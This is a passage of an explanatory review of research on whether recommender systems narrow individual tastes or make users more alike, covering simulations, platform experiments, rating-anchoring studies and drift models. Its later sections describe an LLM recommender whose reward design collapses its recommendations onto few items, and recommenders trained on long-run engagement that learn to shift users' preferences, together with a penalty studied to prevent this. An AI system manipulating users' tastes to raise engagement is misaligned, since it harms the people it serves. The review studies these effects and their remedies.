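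At the end of the two years, simulated Amazon users who had relied more on recommendations were generally more alike, and their purchases were more concentrated. Under SpectralCF, a model that learns from the overall structure of the user-item network, the collective Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, was 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 and 0.95 at a rate of 1. Average similarity between users (the Jaccard index) more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other models, BPR and DCN-V2. In one sample of products under SpectralCF, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, and electrical outlets sold 86% less.

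On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most about 15%, and it fell slightly under one recommender, ItemKNN. The researchers attribute the difference largely to Last.fm's much larger choice of artists, which means listeners have little in common to begin with.

The three models that made Amazon customers most alike were already recommending very little of the catalogue before the simulated users made any choices. In the initial accuracy test, SpectralCF recommended only about 2% of the catalogue to anyone, DCN-V2 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF chose from roughly 25 items for everybody, so users who followed it could hardly avoid becoming more alike. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the lowest coverage and produced the largest rise in similarity. As in the experiments by Krauth and colleagues, a model's built-in tendencies seem to matter at least as much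 as the feedback loop.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, had found that seven recommenders differed just as widely in their effect on similarity among a larger set of Amazon customers. Full adoption raised similarity by up to 110% under LightGCN and lowered it by up to 33% under NeuMF, a neural network. NeuMF was also the most accurate model in the test, so a platform could have kept these customers different from one another without giving up accuracy.

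Both studies also found that individual consumption generally became more even as adoption rose. In the 2025 study, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% under LightGCN and by 35% under NeuMF. This counts as greater individual diversity, even when everyone buys the same things. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, and each customer spread purchases a little more evenly across those same 20.

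### Does the narrowing need a recommender?

With the adoption rate held fixed, however, the average individual Gini coefficient rose over the two years, at every rate and on both datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent broadening is illusory and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what individuals consume.

One of the rates they tested is 0, where users never take a recommendation, so the recommender cannot cause the narrowing at that rate. The curves for different rates rise in similar ways, so there is little sign that recommendations speed up the narrowing. Something else in the simulation must cause much of it, and there are two candidates.

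The first is the model of unaided choice. It gives each user a menu made up of 40% globally popular items, 40% items the user has consumed most often, and 20% items new to the user. Four fifths of the menu therefore consists of hits and old favourites. The chance of choosing item i from the menu is proportional to

exp{[G_u log(1 + s_i) + λ/(1 + s_i) + noise] / τ}

Here s_i is the item's total consumption by everyone, G_u is the user's own Gini coefficient so far, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and τ sets how random the choice is. (The published formula has one more term, but it is the same for every item and cancels out.)

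Because G_u multiplies popularity, users whose consumption is already uneven are drawn more strongly to hits. With τ = 1 and no noise or rarity bonus, a user with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is about 3.9 times as likely to choose an item that people have bought 1,000 times as one they have bought 10 times. With a coefficient of 0.6, the user is 15 times as likely to choose the popular item. Buying more hits tends to raise the user's Gini coefficient further, which creates a feedback loop within the simulated user.

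The choice model can't be the whole explanation, though, because users at rate 1 never use it and their Gini coefficients rise too. The second possible explanation is the measure itself, which applies at every rate. The coefficient uses a cumulative count of how many times a user has consumed each item. Suppose that every month a customer buys coffee and one thing they have never bought before. Their Gini coefficient is 0 after one month, 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two years. It rises even though their habits have not changed and they have bought 25 different things by the end.

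The individual Gini coefficient also leaves out everything the person has never consumed. Someone who buys only two products, each equally often, scores 0, the most diverse result possible.

Comparing different adoption rates at the same date avoids much of this trouble, because rate 0 acts as a control group with the same shoppers and the same measure. This comparison is the better guide to what recommendations cause, although the 2026 study sets it aside as misleading. It shows that recommendations generally made individual consumption more even.

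Consumption can become more even without becoming broader. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered listeners' Gini coefficients but brought few new listeners to either popular or niche artists. It mostly shifted listening among artists that people already played.

Simulated Amazon users became more alike over time even in the control group, where the adoption rate was 0, so recommendations don't explain all of the increase in similarity. The increase was larger at higher adoption rates, and the recommenders account for that difference. These simulations are therefore much stronger evidence that some recommenders make users more alike than that recommendations narrow each user's choices.

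### Recommenders built on language models

None of the recommenders discussed so far uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on whether such models spread attention more widely than older recommenders, partly because recommenders can use them in several ways.

The simplest way to use a language model as a recommender is to describe a user's history to a chatbot and ask for suggestions. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for 50 books, films or musical acts per user, and compared the lists with those of older recommenders on coverage, concentration and popularity. They report that ChatGPT-4 matched or surpassed the older systems while balancing novelty and diversity. That model is now several generations old, and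 the comparison left out any suggestion missing from the test catalogue. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found less popularity bias in recommenders based on language models than in traditional ones.

Results are less favourable when developers train the language model on consumption records. In a common design called a generative recommender, each item has a short code, and the model generates the code of the item it predicts the user will want next. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems and found that the most popular fifth of items made up more than 97% of recommendations. Enlarging the language model in one system from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce this bias. They attribute the bias to training, where codes used mainly by niche items are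 rarely the right answer, so the model learns to avoid them.

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a small language model and SASRec, an older recommender, on the same catalogue. The researchers first trained the language model to predict Amazon customers' next purchases, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for items that SASRec scored highly for each customer. The table shows how many different items were ranked first across all customers. Accuracy is the share of customers whose actual next purchase was in the top ten.

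| | Beauty products: items in first place | Accuracy | Sports products: items in first place | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec on its own | 3,407 | 7.0% | 1,356 | 3.8% |
| Language model, first training | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| After rewards from SASRec's scores | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| After corrected rewards | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

The language model was more accurate than SASRec from the start, but it ranked fewer different items first. On beauty products, it ranked fewer items first than any of the four older models tested. On sports products, its count fell within their range of 603 to 2,191.

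Training on SASRec's scores then made the concentration much worse, even though SASRec gives varied recommendations. Across the two catalogues and two ways of coding items, the number of different items ranked first fell by 36% to 80%. To find out why, Li and colleagues split each score into the item's average over all customers and the part specific to one customer. A model rewarded only for the average ranked just 32 different beauty products first across 15,750 customers, compared with 1,830 for a model rewarded only for the customer-specific part.

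The corrected rewards in the table subtract each item's average and put the remainders on a similar scale. Rewarding the model for correctly predicting the customer's actual next purchase did not cause a collapse either. The choice of reward therefore caused the collapse, rather than reinforcement learning or language models as such.

A language model can also narrow exposure by supplying a recommender's first guesses. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) used one to estimate which comments people would like before any data had come in. The system then showed fewer different comments and concentrated views more heavily than when it started without these estimates. Good first guesses reduce the need for exploration, but a comment given a low estimate may get stuck with it, like video B in the earlier example.

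All these tests measure recommendations at one stage of training or use. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* followed four models through 15 rounds of recommending, choosing and retraining. Two of them, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, are older-style recommenders that score items directly. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, are generative, and OneRec is built on a language model. A language model also played the simulated users, choosing one of five recommended products in each round.

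| | Office products: overlap between users' lists, round 15 | Toys: overlap, round 15 | Toys: Gini coefficient across items, round 1 to round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The study concludes that generative recommenders generally slow both narrowing and convergence. The office-product figures fit that conclusion, but on toys OneRec finished with the most overlap of the four. Its exposure there was already about as concentrated in the first round as SASRec's became by the last, so its slow rise afterward is not much of an advantage.

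Variety within each user's list held up better. The range of product categories shrank in most cases, and the older models lost variety fastest at first. In the most detailed toy categories, OneRec's lists remained more varied than they were at the start. Larger versions of OneRec also kept more of the item codes in use, at least on toys and up to the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real ones. The gap between 0.057 and 0.050 could easily be due to chance. The gap in starting concentration on toys is much larger and appeared before the simulated shoppers had made any choices.

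## What have experiments on real platforms found?

Experiments on real platforms don't rely on assumptions about how users choose, as simulations do. The platform randomly assigns users to groups and gives each group different recommendations, so any difference in what the groups consume comes from the recommendations or from chance. On a podcast service, recommendations narrowed the range of what each user listened to but didn't make users more alike. In an online shop, they made users' choices more alike, with no clear narrowing of each user's range. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments compared their recommenders with different alternatives.

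### Personalised podcasts against popular ones

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home page offered them a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For 405,401 of them, a neural network chose the podcasts using the person's music listening history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

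The control group therefore had a recommender too. The experiment tested personalised recommendations against a list of hits, so it cannot show how either compares with having no recommendations.

Personalisation raised the number of users who streamed at least one podcast by 36.33% and podcast streams per user by 28.90%. All of the increase in streams came from people who would not have tried a podcast otherwise. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened with either list streamed slightly less with the personalised one.

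The researchers measured each person's range by the Shannon entropy of their streams across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. This difference partly reflects who listened, because the personalised list attracted listeners whom the popular list did not. For people who would have listened with either list, the researchers estimated a similar fall of 11.29%, from about 0.9 bits to 0.8. An even split between two categories would be 1 bit.

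The result reverses if the analysis includes everyone in the experiment. Average entropy then rose by 21.16%, because people who streamed nothing count as zero and the personalised list led more people to stream. The higher average mainly reflects this increase in listeners, and does not mean that any listener's range grew.

Holtz and colleagues measured differences between listeners by comparing each person's mix of categories with the average mix:

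ID = (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(Γ_j, Γ̄)]²

Here n is the number of listeners, Γ_j lists the share of listener j's streams in each category, and Γ̄ is the average of those lists. The cosine is 1 when a listener's mix matches the average and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The value of the formula rose by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Listening also spread more evenly over individual podcasts, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners narrowed their listening and grew less alike, as in the earlier example of four generalists who each end up with a single item.

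The popular lists contributed to this contrast, because everyone of the same gender, age group and country got the same ten podcasts.

The evidence of narrowing is weaker than the percentages make it look. People who listened only because of the personalised list averaged about 1.5 streams each, and Spotify hid the list once a user had streamed or followed any podcast. With so few streams, entropy depends heavily on how creators labelled their shows. A single stream gives 0 bits if the show has one category tag and 2 bits if it has four. Holtz and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people streaming shows with fewer tags.

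Most of the difference appeared on the home page, where listeners' entropy was 17.70% lower in the personalised group. In the rest of the app it was 3.31% lower, and the increase in differences between listeners was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the listening elsewhere may have been to podcasts people had first found on the shelf.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. The follow-up lasted until mid-July 2019, but in late May Spotify launched the personalised shelf for everyone. From then on, the two groups may have become more similar partly because the former control group now had the shelf too.

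### Narrowing in news, music and films

A German news site with more than 20 million monthly visitors ran a much longer experiment, from December 2017 to May 2018, described in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021). Editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. At each visit, the site randomly filled the fourth position with either the editor's choice or an article from the topic that the reader seemed most likely to click on. The software predicted this from the reader's own past clicks and other readers' current clicks.

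The researchers measured each reader's range with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, an economic measure of market concentration. They took the percentage of a reader's clicks that went to each news category, squared each percentage and added up the results. A reader who clicks on only one category scores 10,000, and one who splits their clicks evenly between two scores 5,000. Readers averaged about 7,500, and personalisation raised the index for clicks on the fourth place by 6%. For someone who reads only two categories, this is like going from an 85/15 split to 88/12.

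Reading narrowed more among people who visited more often, and among people whose reading was already narrow before the experiment. Claussen and colleagues interpret the link with visits as a "rabbit hole", in which the software keeps reinforcing what a reader already likes. The software needs data to personalise well, and readers with three or fewer earlier visits clicked more on the editor's choice. But the researchers did not control how often people visited, so frequent visitors' reading may have narrowed more for other reasons.

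The fourth place received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so we can't infer much from the experiment about a fully personalised news feed. Its setup does resemble that of many established publishers, which typically personalise some parts of the site but let editors control the core, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025).

For music, the evidence of narrowing is mostly observational. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion streams by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector of 40 numbers, learnt from 850 million playlists, so that songs which often appear on the same playlists have similar vectors. A user's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening:

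GS = Σ w_j cos(s_j, μ) / Σ w_j

Here s_j is the vector for song j, w_j is how often the user played it, and μ is the average of the user's song vectors, weighted by plays. A specialist scores close to 1. Someone who divides their listening equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles scores 0.71. Entropy and the Gini coefficient would be the same for two Beatles songs as for a funk song and a Gregorian chant, but this score would differ.

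Anderson and colleagues compared the diversity of music that users found through search, their own library or other users' playlists with the diversity of music from personalised playlists, radio and playlists compiled by editors. Nearly everyone's self-directed listening was more diverse. This does not establish that recommendations narrow listening, because people may use them when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. Some of the less diverse listening also came from editors' playlists, not from algorithms.

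More diverse listeners were also more likely to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers in July 2018, the share who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers among specialists and 5 points above it among generalists. Among highly active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below. The researchers note that a strong interest in music could explain both varied listening and loyalty, so broadening recommendations would not necessarily keep people subscribed.

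Listeners whose range grew over that year also shifted from recommended music towards their own libraries and playlists. This too is a correlation. Relying less on recommendations may have broadened their listening, or broader interests may have led them to rely less on recommendations.

In the randomised part of the study, Spotify spent one week varying the order of songs in seven playlists, each devoted to a decade of music, for 540,000 users of its free service. Ranking songs by closeness to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised streams by 25.66% among specialists and by 10.03% among generalists. The test recorded streams and skips but not diversity, so it provides no causal evidence of narrowing. The results suggest why a platform that wants more streams would recommend close matches, especially to people whose listening is already narrow.

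Records from the film-rating site MovieLens suggest that following recommendations may go with less narrowing. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) compared films using the tags users had given them. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time, but viewing narrowed less among people who watched recommended films, and they gave higher ratings.

MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous from the start. GroupLens, the laboratory that runs the site, titled its summary *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, but the data don't support so strong a causal claim. In the simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, people's consumption narrows even without recommendations, and recommendations slow the narrowing, which could explain the MovieLens result.

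### Convergence in an online shop

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment in which the control group saw no recommendations. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer and included 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products.

Just over a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that other viewers of the current item had also viewed. A similar share saw a panel of products that buyers of the item had also bought. Both panels used collaborative filtering, which finds patterns in what different people view or buy without using information about the products. They also used the visitor's own history. The remaining 77% of visitors saw no panel.

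Both panels concentrated views and purchases on fewer kinds of product. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the share of the top five rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The increase in concentration across subcategories was statistically significant in seven of the shop's 16 departments with the purchase-based panel and four with the view-based one. When Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration across individual products instead, the increase was significant in all 16.

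The experiment found no consistent change in the range of things each customer bought, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. Only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought a single item, which can't show how broad their interests are. The Gini coefficient used to measure range made a change even harder to detect because it counted every subcategory in the shop, including those from which the customer bought nothing. Anyone who buys from one or two of several hundred subcategories scores close to 1. The average was about 0.998 in every group, and the groups differed only in the fifth decimal place.

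The result was clearer in the film department. Customers who saw recommendations bought from a wider range of genres, while overall sales became more concentrated. Comedy was the top genre among customers shown the purchase-based panel, and its market share was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the top genre in the control group. This analysis covered only 993 buyers.

The whole shop showed signs of the same pattern. Lee and Hosanagar linked two subcategories whenever at least one customer had bought from both. The five best-selling subcategories were each linked to an average of 36 others in the control group and 52 with the purchase-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations help people explore, but that similar people explore the same things. This convergence resembles the earlier example in which four specialists all move to A and B.

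Recommendations increased purchases of products at every level of popularity. Popular products gained more, so the market share of niche products fell even though their sales rose.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how much the designs vary. In the last column, "not reported" means the study gives no result for how its recommender affected differences between people.

| Study | Setting | Compared with | Each person's range | Differences between people |
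|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts, two weeks in 2019, randomised | Popular podcasts in the user's demographic group | Narrower | Larger |
| Claussen and colleagues | News, over 20 weeks in 2017–18, randomised | An editor's choice | Narrower | Not reported |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Shopping, two weeks in 2013, randomised | No recommendations | No consistent change | Smaller, judging by more concentrated sales |
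| Anderson and colleagues | Music, 2018–19, observational | The same users' self-directed listening | Narrower | Not reported |
| Nguyen, Hui and colleagues | Films, up to 2014, observational | Users who did not take recommendations | Less narrowing | Not reported |

The opposite results in the last column need not conflict. Suppose four people would choose A, B, C and D on their own. A personalised recommender leads two of them to A and two to B, while a popularity list leads all four to A. The average Jaccard index over pairs of people is 0 without recommendations, 0.33 with the personalised recommender and 1 with the popularity list. An experiment would therefore show that the personalised recommender makes people more alike if the comparison is with no recommendations, and less alike if it is with the popularity list.

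The studies' different control groups are a more likely explanation for their opposite results on concentration than whether they measured products or categories. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the studies may also disagree because earlier research counted sales of individual products, while theirs looked at categories. That cannot be the main reason for the opposite results, because the Gini coefficient in the Holtz study fell across individual podcasts, whereas the retailer's rose for both individual products and subcategories.

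More recent estimates from Netflix also depend on what its recommender is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Engagement | Overall diversity of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | Falls by 16% | Hardly improves |
| Popularity ranking | Falls by 12% | Falls substantially |
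| Matrix factorisation | Falls by 4% | Falls substantially |

These are a model's predictions, not experimental results. Like the podcast study, they indicate that personalised recommendations spread consumption more widely than a popularity list does. They also suggest that the choice of algorithm matters, since matrix factorisation is also personalised but gave a different result. The retailer's panels used an older form of collaborative filtering, so the increase in concentration they caused in 2013 may be larger than a current system would cause. The Netflix figures measure overall diversity, so they do not show whether each viewer's own range is wider or narrower. The randomised evidence of individual narrowing still comes from the podcast and news experiments of 2017–19.

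Some newer experiments compare one personalised system with another. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes one in which Netflix kept a control group on the recommender it had before its 2025 improvements. This design can isolate the effect of a year of improvements on the concentration of viewing, but not the effect of personalisation as a whole. The same limit applies to the short-video tests by Su and colleagues, in which both groups had personalised feeds and one group's feed explored more.

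The kind of service probably matters as well. The news site personalised a choice among about 80 articles for people who might return every day, while the retailer had a thousand times as many products and mostly one-time buyers. The same algorithms can have different effects on different catalogues. In the 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, greater reliance on recommendations made individual consumption much more even among Last.fm listeners under every recommender, but changed its evenness only mildly among Amazon customers.

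These experiments also captured little of the feedback loop. Spotify chose its podcast recommendations in advance and did not update them during the two weeks, so the loop could not operate. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but most of the new data came from visitors who had seen no panel, which weakened the loop.

The news site updated its predictions daily for months, which gave the feedback loop time to work, but only through one place on the page. The German study also has no result on whether readers became more alike. Chaney and colleagues produced growing convergence by repeatedly retraining a simulated recommender, but these field experiments leave that effect largely untested.

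## Do recommenders change tastes or only choices?

The experiments at Spotify and the Canadian retailer recorded what people chose while seeing recommendations, not what they liked. A change of taste should persist after the recommendations stop, or show up when people rate items without knowing what the system predicted.

Few studies have tested whether recommenders change people's tastes or only their choices. In the follow-up to Spotify's podcast experiment, the effects shrank quickly. Laboratory experiments show that seeing a predicted rating moves people's own ratings towards it, but they don't show that it changes how much people enjoy the item. An experiment on X gives indirect evidence of lasting effects on political views. The most serious claim, that a recommender could make its users easier to predict, rests on simulations.

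### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services show users a predicted rating for a film or product. If the prediction influences the user's own rating, that rating is not an independent report of their taste.

Cosley and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings influence users' own ratings on MovieLens in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). They asked users to re-rate films. Some users saw no prediction, while others saw a "prediction" based on their earlier rating, either unchanged, raised by one point or lowered by one point. Users tended to rate films higher when the prediction had been raised and lower when it had been lowered, although they could also detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

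The lecture notes *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009) report that about 60% of repeat ratings matched the original, and that more of them matched when users saw an accurate prediction. Many people are evidently unsure whether a film deserves three stars or four, so a displayed prediction can influence their rating.

These users were remembering films they had seen. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested people who had just watched something for the first time. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same little-known sitcom episode of about 24 minutes and rated it on a five-star scale. A control group saw no prediction. Everyone else saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, assigned at random, either before or after the episode. The researchers told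 some participants that the system was still in early development, to test whether they would give its prediction less weight.

The second experiment used a working recommender and shifted its real predictions up or down. The third used jokes, and each participant saw predictions shifted by varying amounts.

Ratings moved towards the displayed predictions. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they are given and adjust too little. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as continuous and linear, so doubling the shift in a prediction roughly doubled the shift in ratings.

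Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but sees the system's prediction of 4 and gives it 3.5. The recorded error is half a star instead of a whole one. The system then trains on the 3.5 rating, which partly reinforces its mistaken prediction.

### Enjoyment or reporting?

A high predicted rating might lead people to expect a good programme and therefore enjoy it more. Or they might enjoy it no more than they otherwise would have, but give it more stars. Only a change in enjoyment would suggest a change of taste, and even then it might apply to just one episode.

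The timing helps to separate these explanations. A prediction shown after the episode cannot change how much anyone laughed while watching, so it can only affect how they remember the episode or report their opinion.

Later work by the same group suggests that reporting accounts for at least some of the effect. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues varied how the prediction was displayed. Graphical displays biased ratings less than numbers did, though no display removed the bias. They identify scale compatibility as one cause. A prediction of 4.5 stars carries over easily to a star rating because both use the same scale.

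*Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk abstract from ERIM, a management research institute in Rotterdam, reports that displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. This supports the view that people were not only copying the rating they saw, since a number of stars can't be copied directly into a price. But a buyer who knows little about a product can reasonably treat a high predicted rating as information about its quality, and so pay more for it without any change in what they like.

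The laboratory experiments took ratings right after viewing, with the prediction fresh in mind, so they show that predictions changed the ratings people gave, but not whether they changed how much people enjoyed the show. A better test would bring the sitcom viewers back a month later, show them no prediction, and ask them to rate the episode again or choose between another episode and something else. If the people who had seen a prediction of "4.5" still liked the show more, the prediction would have affected more than their original rating.

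### Models of drifting preferences

Researchers have relied mainly on mathematical models to study changes over longer periods. Chaney and colleagues' simulation keeps preferences fixed, while other models let them change gradually.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, built such a model around matrix factorisation. Preference amplification is their term for a user's interests narrowing towards recommended content. The system gives item x the score s = u · x, where u is its current vector for the user, and predicts that the user will like the item with probability

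σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A score of 0 means a 50% chance. The system picks items at random but favours high scores, showing item x with a probability f(x) proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score. When β is large, it almost always shows the top-scoring item.

The user's actual probability of liking the item differs from the prediction:

π(x) = σ(s) + γ α(s) r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²)

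Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed. The drift function r(s) has the same sign as the item's score and shrinks at the extremes, where opinions are already firm. The factor α(s) is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

After each response, the system moves the user's vector a little in the direction that reduces its prediction error. The average update is

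u_new = u + η Σ f(x) [π(x) − σ(s)] x

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The user always reacts more strongly than the system predicts, so the system raises its estimate. The user's reaction depends on that estimate, and is again stronger than the new prediction.

The table gives a worked example for a single item with x = 1, η = 1, γ = 0.5 and a starting score of 0.5.

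| Round | Score | Predicted chance of a like | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 66% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 1.44 | 81% | 85% |

In this example, the system's prediction changes much more than the user does. The prediction rises by 19 percentage points, while the actual chance rises by about 6.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector gets longer at every step if it doesn't start at exactly zero and the items vary along every dimension the model uses. The vector can stay unchanged only if it is all zeros, where the system predicts 50% for every item, and any slight leaning makes it grow. If the item features are also uncorrelated and on a common scale, every score moves further from zero, so the user keeps liking the favoured items more and the others less.

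These results depend heavily on the assumption about users. The model defines the true reaction as more extreme than the prediction, even for items the user has never seen, so the system's predictions can never fully match users' reactions. The proof requires every item to have some chance of appearing, but it does not require the system to favour high scores, so random recommendations would produce the same growth. The theorem shows what would happen if people reacted this way. It does not show that they do, or that ranking by score causes the growth.

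Ranking by score has a clearer effect on what the simulated users see. The researchers ran the model on 100,000 artificial items and on real ratings of films and songs. With a larger β, the recommendations concentrated faster on whatever the user had seemed to like at the start.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested remedies for drift towards harmful content. Removing harmful items for everyone did not stop the drift. Even when these items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, users who leaned towards them saw them more and more often, because ordinary items with similar features led users to them.

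Learning more slowly about each user worked better, because the system reacted less to each new response and its recommendations stayed more varied. In some versions, the learning rate shrank over time. In another, the system made smaller changes to features on which a user already had a high value.

The test on Facebook's video recommender only adjusted videos' scores, because changing how a live system learns was impractical. The researchers selected people for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook permits. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group of 37,000 people and left them unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

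The test shows that a platform can interrupt this kind of concentration without losing engagement, but it provides little evidence about whether tastes changed. The gap between the groups may have widened because treated users were losing interest in the videos, or because the recommender was collecting fewer responses to the videos and lowering its estimates. The second explanation could result from the ordinary feedback loop alone, even if users' preferences stayed fixed.

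Other models assume that people's tastes move towards whatever they see. For example, tastes might lie on a scale from −1 to 1, with each recommendation moving the user a tenth of the way towards the item shown. A user who starts at 0.2 and sees only items at 1 reaches about 0.9 after 20 recommendations. If the system shows items at −1 and 1 equally often, the same user drifts towards the middle. Unlike in the amplification model, what the system shows determines where the user ends up.

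In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a recommender that treats each user's preferences as fixed while its own recommendations are changing them. It is a contextual bandit, which is a bandit algorithm, as described earlier, that takes account of who the user is. They replaced the random sequence of recommendations and responses with equations for its average path, which let them work out where the recommender and users end up in the long run.

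Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what the population prefers, despite its mistaken assumption. The outcome depends heavily on how much the recommender explores rather than repeating what has worked, and exploring less can polarise users' preferences. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a similar result by Rossi and colleagues (2021), in which users' opinions lie between two opposing positions and move further apart when news recommendations are less random. They also describe a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022) in which users move towards items that fit their existing views and reject items that don't.

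Whether exploration protects people's tastes therefore depends on how they react to unfamiliar items. A varied feed keeps them near the middle if they move towards what they see, but could push them further out if they reject what doesn't fit. The models cannot show which reaction is realistic, because each is built on an assumption about how people react.

### Why long-run reward could favour predictable users

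In these models, drift is a side effect that the recommender does not take into account. A recommender trained on long-run reward could learn to produce drift systematically.

Most recommenders choose the items predicted to get the best immediate response. Reinforcement learning can instead train a system to maximise total engagement over many sessions. This training favours any sequence of recommendations that raises the total, including one that does so by changing the user's tastes.

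Suppose a user with mixed tastes engages with 50% of the items a recommender shows, while a user with one strong interest would engage with 80%. The system could push the first user towards a single interest by showing items they like less at first. Their engagement would fall to 40% for ten recommendations, then rise to 80%. Steering the user this way yields 4 engagements on average instead of 5 over the first ten recommendations, but 76 instead of 50 over a hundred. A system trained to maximise engagement over ten recommendations would not steer the user, but one trained on the hundred-recommendation total would, even if nobody intended it and the system had no concept of manipulation.

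In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed in simulation that recommenders can shift users' preferences. They represent each user's preference as an angle on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. Consistent users are easier to satisfy, so recommenders can get more engagement from them. Users also gradually adopt preferences that would be satisfied by the content they expect to see, an assumption taken from a model in economics.

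The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-run one. The long-run recommender drove users away from their original preferences and into one narrow region. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser extent.

Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal this, since they count a satisfied user as a success however that user came to be satisfied. Carroll and colleagues therefore value the items that users chose in two additional ways. One uses the preferences each user had at the start. The other uses the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Their penalty adds these two values to the training objective:

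reward = r(current) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(natural)

Here r is the value of the chosen items under the preferences in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the additional terms. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight. A recommender then gets little credit for items that appeal to users only because it has changed their preferences.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
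|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender had the highest engagement, but what users chose had no value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty raised that value to 6.21.

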